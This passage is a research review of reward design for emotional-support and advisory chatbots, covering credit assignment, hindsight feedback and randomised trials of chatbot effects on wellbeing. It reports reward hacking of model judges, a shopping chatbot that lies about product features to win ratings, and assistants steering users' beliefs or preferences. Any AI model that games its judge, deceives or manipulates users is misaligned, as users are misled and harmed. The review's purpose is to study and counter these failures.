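In the proof, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over a conversation of *T* turns reduces to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The policy can affect the last state but not the first, so the guarantee needs a further condition for conversations that end. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, setting the potential of every final state to zero is enough. Without that step, the best policy can change, according to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023).

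In MICA, the potential is the negative of the distance. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one. The starting distance is fixed, so the policy that earns the most is also the one that leaves users closest to full support. The progress rewards therefore spread a single final reward over the conversation without changing the goal. MICA has no other reward, so if the final potential were set to zero, every conversation would earn the same total and the model would learn nothing.

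Two features of MICA fall outside the guarantee. It discounts returns but leaves γ out of the differences. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the algebra for this case. With γ = 0.95, the effect is an extra penalty of 5% of the remaining distance after each reply. Early relief can therefore have a higher return than slightly greater relief that comes later. A conversation that goes from 10 to 4 with the first reply has a return of 6. One that stays at 10 for two replies and then drops to 3.5 with the third leaves the user better off, but its return is only 5.87.

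MICA also gives half the weight to a reply's immediate reward, regardless of what happens afterwards, which no potential function can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues describe their reward as inspired by potential-based shaping in one place and, less accurately, as obtained through it in another. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explicitly does not claim the guarantee of potential-based shaping for its own progress rewards, which also lack the discount correction.

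Some designers depart from the theorem on purpose. In *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), a counselling model earns up to 1 point for improving the client's emotion and 0.5 for moving to the next stage of counselling, or 2.5 if the client's emotion score is already above 70. This encourages the model to comfort first and advance later, so the reward builds in a view of good counselling rather than only helping the model learn.

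### CTC-GRPO: sharing out credit within a conversation

Zhu and colleagues kept GRPO's final reward and used feedback at each turn only to divide the credit. Their method, Centered Turn-Credit GRPO (CTC-GRPO), takes the changes in the user's negative emotion and relationship score that EIBench already records. A reply's turn reward is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the rise in relationship, divided by 100. Its advantage is then

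the conversation's GRPO advantage + α × (the reply's turn reward − the conversation's average turn reward)

where α is 15. Take a conversation with an advantage of +0.5 and turn rewards of 0.01, 0 and 0.05. Their average is 0.02, so the adjustments are −0.15, −0.30 and +0.45, and the three replies receive 0.35, 0.20 and 0.95. The average is still 0.5. If the conversation had gone badly, with an advantage of −0.5, the third reply would have received only −0.05, so training would hardly discourage it.

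Subtracting the average matters because the final reward already includes the overall improvement. Without that step, each of the three replies would gain another 0.3, and training would count the improvement twice.

With Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score on EIBench from −22.4 to +22.4. The model reached only +10.0 when the average was not subtracted. Without turn rewards, it reached −4.9 and stopped improving after about 80 training steps. All three versions used the same simulator and final reward, so the differences between their scores are good evidence that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

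The adjustments keep a conversation's average credit the same, but they can still credit the wrong reply. Suppose flattery raises a user's turn reward by 0.05 and the user sinks back by the same amount after the next reply. Although the two changes cancel out, in a two-turn conversation the flattering reply gains 0.75 in credit and the reply to the disappointed user loses 0.75.

Results with other simulated users were more modest. The trained 32B model scored +28.7 with Qwen3-Max as the user, higher than all 15 models on the leaderboard. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, it scored +18.9, lower than seven of those models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself. On SAGE, the trained 8B model rose only from 16.3 to 28.7. RLVER's 7B model, which began at a similar level but trained with SAGE's own simulator, reached 79.2. Much of what these models learn therefore seems specific to the users and scenarios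 they trained on.

One published example also raises a question about what the training taught. In the refund case where the untrained Qwen3-8B kept repeating the 14-day rule, the trained model found that the real problem was a missing feature. It then promised to log a request to fix this and to credit the customer for the wasted time. Zhu and colleagues say that this fits the policy, and it is plainly better customer service if the promises are kept. But the conversation ends there, so the simulated customer never learns whether the credit arrived.

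### Scoring a reply by simulating what follows

A more direct approach to credit assignment is to try different replies at the same point and compare the conversations that follow. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did this for writing, coding and maths. For each candidate reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, and a program scores the whole exchange for task success, length and how engaging it was. The reply's reward is its average score over several continuations. Since the candidates share the same history, the difference between their averages estimates the effect of choosing one reply over another, at least with this simulated user.

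Branching at every turn of a long conversation produces exponentially many continuations, so Zhang and colleagues avoided it. Wu and colleagues branched from one turn at a time and looked no more than three turns ahead. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between benefit and computation.

In one case, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words but left out several details. One reply supplied code immediately, and another asked for the missing details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, which turned out to be wrong. Looking two turns ahead favored the reply that asked for details, because the user's answers led to a program that worked. Look-ahead could help reply B in the same way if its benefit appears within the next few messages.

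On a separate test, the trained model requested clarification for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. It also answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, so some of its requests for clarification were unnecessary.

*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) uses look-ahead to reward replies. Each reply is meant to encourage certain personal values, and its reward is the number of times those values appear in the user's next few messages, with later mentions counting for less. This avoids using a model to estimate how users feel, but a simulated user may just repeat what the system says.

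### Gaming the judge

These methods extend the horizon from one reply to between eight and thirty turns. They can credit reply B if the user realises something during the conversation, but not if the benefit comes from a talk with the partner on Thursday. The judge is also still a language model, so training will teach the system to produce whatever the judge scores too highly.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but scores on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once or ended by offering two options.

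The researchers thought that longer conversations might fix this, because the repetition would appear in the reward model's input. They let the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded the average score. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and some of the same habits returned. Retraining the reward model to score those habits lower mostly led to new ones. It worked better to have a second language model look for suspicious habits every few steps and write penalties for them. In the original single-reply set-up, this kept the benchmark score at about 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without penalties.

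*Echo-N1* reports severe gaming when a reward model scored empathetic replies on a continuous scale, and less when the judge compared each reply with a reference and gave a pass or fail. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models exploited a small judge by writing long replies, repeating affirmations and being excessively polite. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5.

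Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both checked whether their models had just learned to write longer replies, and found that they hadn't. This rules out the simplest way to raise the reward, but the models could still have learned to praise users excessively or make promises that nobody checks. Zhang and colleagues replaced MICA's judge with two others, and EMPA scores changed by at most 2.7 points. The method therefore doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but this test wouldn't reveal a fault that all three judges share.

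The judge can also base its scores on people's own ratings. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) gives a language model ten real support conversations, with the help-seekers' ratings of their distress before and after, and has it predict the final rating for a new conversation. The prediction may be wrong, especially once training has produced replies unlike any in the examples, but it is based on ratings from people with real problems.

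### Training across several sessions

A few projects extend beyond a single conversation. After each session, the counselling system in *TheraMind* (2025) reviews how well its approach worked and adjusts its strategy for the next. *PsychEval* (2026) provides a reinforcement learning environment with simulated clients over several sessions. According to *PsychAgent* (2026), most earlier systems of this kind stop learning once training is over. It aims to extract new counselling skills from past sessions and build them into the model. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach an assistant which of a user's preferences to remember, based on what helps in later sessions.

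A reward that depends on the next session could in principle credit reply B for the conversation with the partner, but if the clients are simulated, that conversation is invented too.

### Tests with real users

Simulated users are hard to replace with people in training because training takes so many replies. One run of CTC-GRPO on the 8B model used about 256,000 simulated replies. Testing a finished model with people takes far fewer replies, and two teams have run such tests for practical tasks.

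Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the model trained with look-ahead were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original model. Ratings of the original fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained model kept rising. Some people complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

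Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a booking assistant with rewards for the simulated user's emotion after each reply and for completing the task. With the emotion reward alone, simulated sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404, but the share of tasks completed fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. With both rewards, sentiment rose to 0.352 and completion to 58.0%. A second base model did not show this conflict between sentiment and completion. Paid participants rated how they felt after using the system at an average of 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the base system. Each system received about 100 ratings, and the researchers did not report the difference as significant. The participants wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users had.

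For emotional support, the evidence comes only from simulated users and model judges. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues evaluated their trained models this way, and the human comparisons on EIBench covered the 15 leaderboard models but not the models trained with CTC-GRPO. Adding those models to the comparisons would be a cheap first test of whether people notice the improvement measured with the simulator.

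## Feedback given after the consequences are known

A simulated conversation ends before the user acts on it, so even a reward for the whole conversation can't depend on what happens next. Another approach is to collect feedback after the user has acted and can see the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in detail, though for shopping and similar advice rather than emotional support.

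### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues separate the conversation from the period afterwards, in which the user acts. The user's *utility* is the discounted sum of the rewards in that later period, and each reward depends on the state of the world and on what the user does. There are two ways to estimate it:

- The *foresight value* is the utility the user expects when the conversation ends, averaged over the states of the world that the user then believes possible.
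- The *hindsight value* is the same utility averaged over the states that a separate simulator believes possible. In practice, the simulator generates an outcome, and a rater judges the conversation after seeing it.

In the shopping experiments, buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that lacks a required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

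Suppose none of the televisions on sale has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the user buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. A dishonest one says the cheapest set has 8K, and the user buys it expecting a utility of 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore scores one point higher than the honest answer if users give feedback at the end of the conversation, but one point lower if they give it after delivery.

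The argument for hindsight has four steps:

1. A reply can raise a user's expectations without changing what is available or what will happen.
2. Ratings at the end of a conversation depend partly on those expectations, so training on them favours replies that raise expectations, true or not.
3. If the outcome comes from a simulator that has not seen the reply, a false claim can't make the outcome of a given choice look better. It can only lead the user to a different choice.
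4. Ratings based on that outcome therefore give the system no reason to exaggerate.

The last step assumes that raters judge by the outcome. Raters in RLHS also remember the conversation, so they could still rate a reply somewhat higher for being charming. This matters little with televisions, because a missing feature is hard to overlook.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the more of the future a rater sees, the closer their ratings come to those of a rater who sees all of it. How much a rater needs to see depends on the discount. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, events after the first week can still account for up to 43% of the largest possible difference in utility, and events after 30 days for up to about 4%.

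### How RLHS works

RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. One comparison in the shopping task works like this:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature and consults the chatbots of two online stores. Each chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't.
2. The customer chooses a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. The simulator supplies the outcome. With *partial hindsight*, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer gets all of it.
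4. The customer says which store gave better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on many such preferences, either through a reward model and PPO or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

Ordinary preference training, the comparison method, leaves out step 3. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the simulator, and each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The next table shows results for the small Llama-2-7B model in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1.

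| Feedback used in training | Algorithm | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction kept rising while utility fell. By the end of PPO training, the average rating was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5, but utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of customers had bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility, although satisfaction ended far lower than under immediate feedback, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have released the model with lower utility.

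The same reversal appeared with Llama-3-8B in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Those tasks had the same structure, with three options, eight listed features and one requirement, so they are weak evidence that the method would work on other kinds of problem. Some of the honesty carried over to other tests. After training on shopping alone, Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. A measure of how much its answers shifted with the user's preferences, a form of sycophancy, hardly changed, going from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

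### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated their satisfaction again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

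| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned the outcome. Satisfaction then fell, which is unsurprising because the researchers had just told many buyers that their television lacked the one feature they needed. The difference in utility is more informative because it shows that people made worse decisions after talking to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

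However, the purchases were imaginary. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, the requirement was not their own, and they lost nothing by returning an item. The study measures whether people notice a factual mismatch when someone points it out, which is much simpler than regretting the end of a relationship.

People who bought nothing received no further information, so they had nothing to regret. A chatbot that put everyone off buying would have a regret rate of zero, but also a utility of zero. Personal advice has the same problem, because someone whom the system talks out of phoning an estranged sister never finds out how the call would have gone.

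### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors do not depend on what the system told the user, so even an inaccurate simulator does not reward the system for misleading the user about the outcome. They tested this by using the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

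In that test, though, the outcome was still whether a listed product met a stated requirement. In personal matters, the simulator would have to invent other people's reactions. Suppose the policy and the simulator have both learned from the same novels that a heartfelt midnight message usually wins a former partner back. The policy can then earn high rewards by persuading users to send such messages, because the simulator will predict a happy reunion each time. The policy would be steering users towards actions whose results the simulator overrates, without influencing the simulator itself.

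Independence therefore protects against exaggeration but not against shared mistakes. Comparing the simulator's forecasts with what happened to real users would reveal those mistakes, but that comparison requires the follow-up data that simulation was meant to replace.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's every time, and its choice of action matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for simulations of shoppers, whose aims the researchers had written down, but it is little evidence that a model can predict how a grieving person will feel later.

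### When the outcome is a feeling

People can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is no comparable record of whether a reply helped someone grieve, and the reply itself partly shapes how the person feels a week later. In the formal model behind RLHS, utility depends on the world and the user's actions. Emotions are part of the user's internal state, which affects utility only through what the user does.

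This causes a problem if the feeling is the outcome that matters. For example, a man whose mother has died might have no decision to make. One reply changes the subject, and another asks what she was like. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, and he does the same things that week in either case, it will predict the same week after both replies and the dialogue system will learn nothing. If the simulator is given the conversation, it can predict different feelings, but a comforting falsehood can also improve the feelings it predicts. A reply claiming that his mother died without pain, when nobody knows whether she did, might produce a happier simulated week than an honest one.

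The method can still handle consequences that result from the user's actions. In the example of the evasive partner, a developer could decide in advance what the partner wants, let the simulated user choose whether to ask, and have a simulator play the partner without seeing the earlier conversation. If reply B, the question, led to a frank talk, it would get credit for the result. Reply A, the reassurance, might encourage a false hope, but it could not change what the partner wanted. Any comfort that either reply gave directly would need a separate measure.

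Developers need to exclude changes in a user's feelings, beliefs or standards that make harmful replies look good, but a simulator can't determine which changes those are. Developers shouldn't treat every influence on feelings as contamination, because consoling someone is supposed to change how they feel.

### When the conversation has changed the judge

Feedback on real outcomes doesn't solve this problem if the person giving it has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about health brings more reward than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves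 of this result, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues work through a simpler case with numbers. A system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he initially doesn't want. Each exposure loses 100 points by his original standards but gains 100 points once he believes the theories. If Bob judges each step as it happens, the influence produces a net gain from the third step onwards. If the final, converted Bob judges every step, it produces a net gain immediately, because he approves even of the step that converted him. They say that such final judgments give "carte blanche for influence incentives".

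Judging a system by the user's original preferences can also go wrong. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns a user's values at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. It then encourages those ways of thinking, even if he would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to having no system. In some of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

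Approval given later is thus good evidence when people have since learned something the system could not control, such as how a phone call went, but weak evidence when they have only had longer to get used to an idea the system gave them. They may then see nothing to regret, like the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs.

People can also endorse choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) extends research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. It found that annotators of AI replies did not detect when researchers had swapped their preferences. A user who says a week later that a decision was entirely their own may be sincere and still not know how much the system shaped it.

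### Asking real users later

Instead of simulating the week after a conversation, Anderson and colleagues propose sending follow-up questions days or weeks later to users who opt in. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after validating the questions. They could train by comparing whole conversations and preferring those that people regretted less, so they wouldn't have to decide which reply caused the regret. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and intrusive, and recommend collecting as little data as possible and protecting users' privacy.

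Many users won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In the invented example, 40% of users improve after reassurance and 60% after a question, with 1,000 users hearing each reply. A week later, the app asks how things are going. Only 8% of the users who improved after the question answer, because most of them have talked to their partner and no longer open the app. Among all other users, 20% answer.

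| Reply | Answers from users who improved | Answers from users who did not | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Question | 48 | 80 | 37.5% |

The better reply now looks slightly worse. Without assumptions about the missing users, anywhere from 4.8% to 92% of the second group could have improved. Adding users would not narrow that range if the same share didn't answer. It would help more to email or phone a smaller random sample and try hard to reach everyone in it, including people who have stopped using the system.

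### Memory and present mood

Follow-up questions often ask people to remember how they felt. *Misremembering Solitude* (Lay, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that memories of the past few hours or days are biased towards the most intense and most recent moments. When recalling several weeks, people rely more on beliefs about themselves, such as "I am a happy person". In the paper's own study, 319 people in the UK and Hong Kong reported how they felt five times a day for a week, then recalled the week. Those who sought solitude for its own sake tended to remember feeling better when alone than they had reported at the time.

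Present mood can also affect answers to questions about change, such as "Are you better than last week?" Medical researchers have studied this because doctors often ask patients such questions. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* describes findings that a patient's current state often influences the answer more than their earlier state does, though the answers are still strongly related to measured change. In *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, current state explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, and adding the earlier state raised this to no more than about 15%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

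The bias may be worse for people with a recent history of depression, who are among the most important users to consider here. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* found that they remembered their daily emotions more negatively. A reply that helped such a person might look ineffective if the follow-up relied on their memory.

One remedy is to ask about present mood twice and subtract one score from the other. *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales* did this with a scale from 0 to 4, where higher means worse. A patient who went from "severely" to "mildly" unhappy improved by 2 points and didn't have to remember their earlier mood. For a dialogue system, this means asking before the first message and again a week later.

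Subtracting one rating from the other also has a weakness, because people may use the scale differently the second time. *Is retrospective assessment of health-related quality of life valid?* explains that major events can shift a person's internal standards. After a bereavement, someone might call a mood "mild" that they would have called "severe" a month earlier. If users are randomly assigned one of two acceptable replies, these errors should affect both groups about equally and largely cancel out in the comparison, unless one of the replies changes how people use the scale.

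### What regret can measure

Regret is more closely tied to a decision than mood is. A person can be sad a week after ending a relationship and still be glad they ended it. But regret about a personal decision depends on imagining what would have happened otherwise, which a shopper with a specification sheet never has to do.

Good decisions can also turn out badly. If a user asks an evasive partner for a frank talk and the partner leaves, the user may regret asking, even though the relationship had no future. Averaging over many users reduces the effect of luck, but it won't remove people's tendency to blame the last thing they did. Asking both "Do you wish you had decided differently?" and "Knowing only what you knew then, would you decide the same way?" would help separate bad luck from bad advice. A record of what the user did and learned gives some protection against answers the system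 has shaped.

### Systems that learn from real outcomes

Some systems already learn from events that happen after they answer. In *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (2026), a large model writes several pieces of advice about the same market data, and a judge ranks them using what happened next. A smaller model learns to imitate the best ones, then trains on comparisons between its own best and worst advice. *Future-as-Label* (2026) rewards a forecasting model according to how real events turned out.

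Outcomes in these domains are easy to check and barely depend on what the model wrote. Next week's share price, for example, can be used to grade every candidate answer. In emotional support, a developer can observe only how a user felt after the reply they received, not how the same person would have felt after another. The developer therefore has to compare many users who received different replies, ideally assigned at random.

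A health trial comes closer to emotional support. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* describes a plan to enrol 320 US veterans with chronic back pain and compare an AI-guided programme with standard telephone therapy. The programme uses reinforcement learning to adjust the type and intensity of therapy based on patients' daily step counts. This feedback comes from patients' lives outside the sessions, but the system uses it to choose between kinds of support, not to train a language model's replies.

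There appears to be no published account of training a dialogue system's emotional support on users' answers to follow-up questions days or weeks later. The closest claim is about Ash, Slingshot's therapy chatbot. A press release on Fitt Insider says that Ash improves from "both immediate and longer-term signals", but describes them only as signals from the conversation and gives no method or results. Tech Brew (2025) describes the same training as reinforcement learning from human feedback based on user interactions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but also gave no method, so it is unclear whether it meant asking people later or predicting what they would say.

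## Measuring how users feel weeks later

Several research teams have measured how users feel weeks later, but they did so to study chatbots, not to train them. They gave people a chatbot, changed how it behaved or took it away, and repeated the same questionnaires over the following days, weeks or months.

### Why researchers assign chatbots at random

Surveys often find that people who confide in chatbots are worse off. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The companions may have harmed them, but unhappy people also have more reason to use one.

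Asking the same people several times shows which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunn, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, finds the link from chatbot use to loneliness more surprising than the reverse. That link is also less certain, because it depends on the measure used.

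Even a clear order of events doesn't rule out confounding. Someone whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier by June, but they would probably have become lonelier without the chatbot.

Random assignment deals with this problem. If chance decides who gets which chatbot, people with failing marriages end up in every group in roughly equal numbers, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. This applies only to comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. If participants choose how long to chat, comparing heavy and light users has the same weakness as a survey, even within a randomised trial.

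### The questionnaires and what one point means

The usual measure of loneliness is the ULS-8, an eight-item version of a 20-item scale from the University of California, Los Angeles. People rate how often statements such as "I feel left out" apply to them, from 1 to 4. Scores on the short version correlate at 0.91 with those on the full one, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale*, which used the ULS-8 with Iranian students.

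Separate questionnaires measure emotional dependence and problematic use, both with answers from 1 to 5. Psychologists first wrote the nine items of the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) about dependence on other people. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) covers signs of compulsive use, such as preoccupation and loss of control.

The size of a one-point change on the ULS-8 depends on how researchers combine the eight answers. Some average them, which gives a score between 1 and 4, so one point is a large change, equal to moving one step on every item. Others add them up, as in *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness*, which gives a total between 8 and 32. A one-point change in that total is one step on a single item, or 0.125 on the averaged scale.

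To compare changes on different questionnaires, researchers often divide each change by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people's scores differ from one another. A fall of 0.10 SD would take someone from the middle of a group to about the 46th percentile. If total ULS-8 scores had an SD of 5 points, this fall would be half a point, the average change if half the group scored one point lower on one item.

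Short questionnaires make frequent measurement practical. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, measured positive feelings, negative feelings and loneliness every two weeks for six weeks, using a three-item version of a loneliness questionnaire.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation. Some people received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical prompts about topics such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything.

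*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's report on the trial, reports that 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished. On average, those who finished were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but also socialised less. The trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change, because every group had one, and a group without one might have changed in the same way over those four weeks.

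In the first analysis, participants who used either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, and those who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent. However, these comparisons adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. If almost everyone with the engaging voice used it for ten minutes a day, but only the loneliest people typed for that long, comparing ten-minute users would make the voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

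A revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the mode or kind of conversation. This is the result to rely on for the randomised part of the trial. Mode and kind may still have had effects, since each of their nine combinations had only about 109 people.

The other main finding is that people who used the chatbot longer had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Most participants did little more than the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a few did far more. The heaviest users showed significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use. Because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, this might mean that heavy use is harmful, or that people whose month was going badly talked to the chatbot more. OpenAI's report gives some support to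 the second explanation, because participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations.

The trial may also have missed an early rise in dependence, because the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, after participants had used the chatbot for several days.

### Making the same model warmer or cooler

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the model's behaviour directly. They recruited a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% completed the study.

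The model, Llama-3.1-70B, represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a *steering vector*, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model wrote. With a multiplier of +1, the model joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The study used five versions of the model. Participants can't easily override a steering vector through conversation, although they often can override an instruction in the prompt.

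The study also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. This table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are on 100-point scales unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
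| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Mood gains faded with the relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with the relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with the relationship-seeking versions |
| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 SD | |
| Social health at the end | +0.04 SD, not significant | |

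The mood gain fell by 0.12 points per conversation with the relationship-seeking versions and by a non-significant 0.04 with the others. If both declines were linear, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions would have shrunk from about 3.3 points in the first conversation to 1.8 in the twentieth.

The emotional health measure combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health measure combined loneliness and social connectedness. The margin of error for emotional health was ±0.05 SD, so this is good evidence that any effect on the average person was tiny. The immediate gains in mood also clearly did not accumulate. Summing the extra mood from twenty conversations would give the warmer versions a return of about 50 points, yet their users' emotional health was no better at the end of the month.

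A developer's choice between these versions would depend on the measure used. Users rated the warmer ones higher, even at the twentieth conversation, though by much less than at the first. They were less sad to part with the cooler ones, and their emotional health was no better with either. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like warm behaviour in the long run.

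Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, a multiplier of about +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The typical 2025 model matched a multiplier of +0.28, fairly close to the peak.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. To find out whether this was harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. The emotional-topics group was doing about as well as these people, while the politics group was doing slightly better. This suggests that the emotional-topics group missed a benefit more than it was harmed, but people were not randomly assigned between the studies, so this comparison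 is weaker than the others.

### Five days of personalised advice

Memory made no difference to mood or health in that trial. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) focused on personalisation and chose a topic where it might matter more. Its 992 participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model had no information about the participants. For another, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long survey.

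People felt closer to the model with each session, by about 0.15 points a day, and rated it as more useful and competent. The increase was about the same in all three groups, so it came from repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation also didn't significantly affect people's regret about what they had shared or decided during the study, or their general confidence in their own abilities. Disclosure of personal information grew faster among people using the memory-based model, but they didn't report more intimate conversations.

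The study lasted five days, a short time for effects on a friendship or a marriage to appear, and the researchers took their last measurements right after the final conversation. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot. It is therefore better evidence about how quickly people warm to an AI adviser than about whether the advice helped them. It does suggest that a developer can't stop users from growing closer to an AI just by switching off its memory.

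### Taking AI assistants away

Zhao and colleagues ran a trial of two-week and one-day breaks from AI between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. To take part, people had to be using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop for $40 a week.

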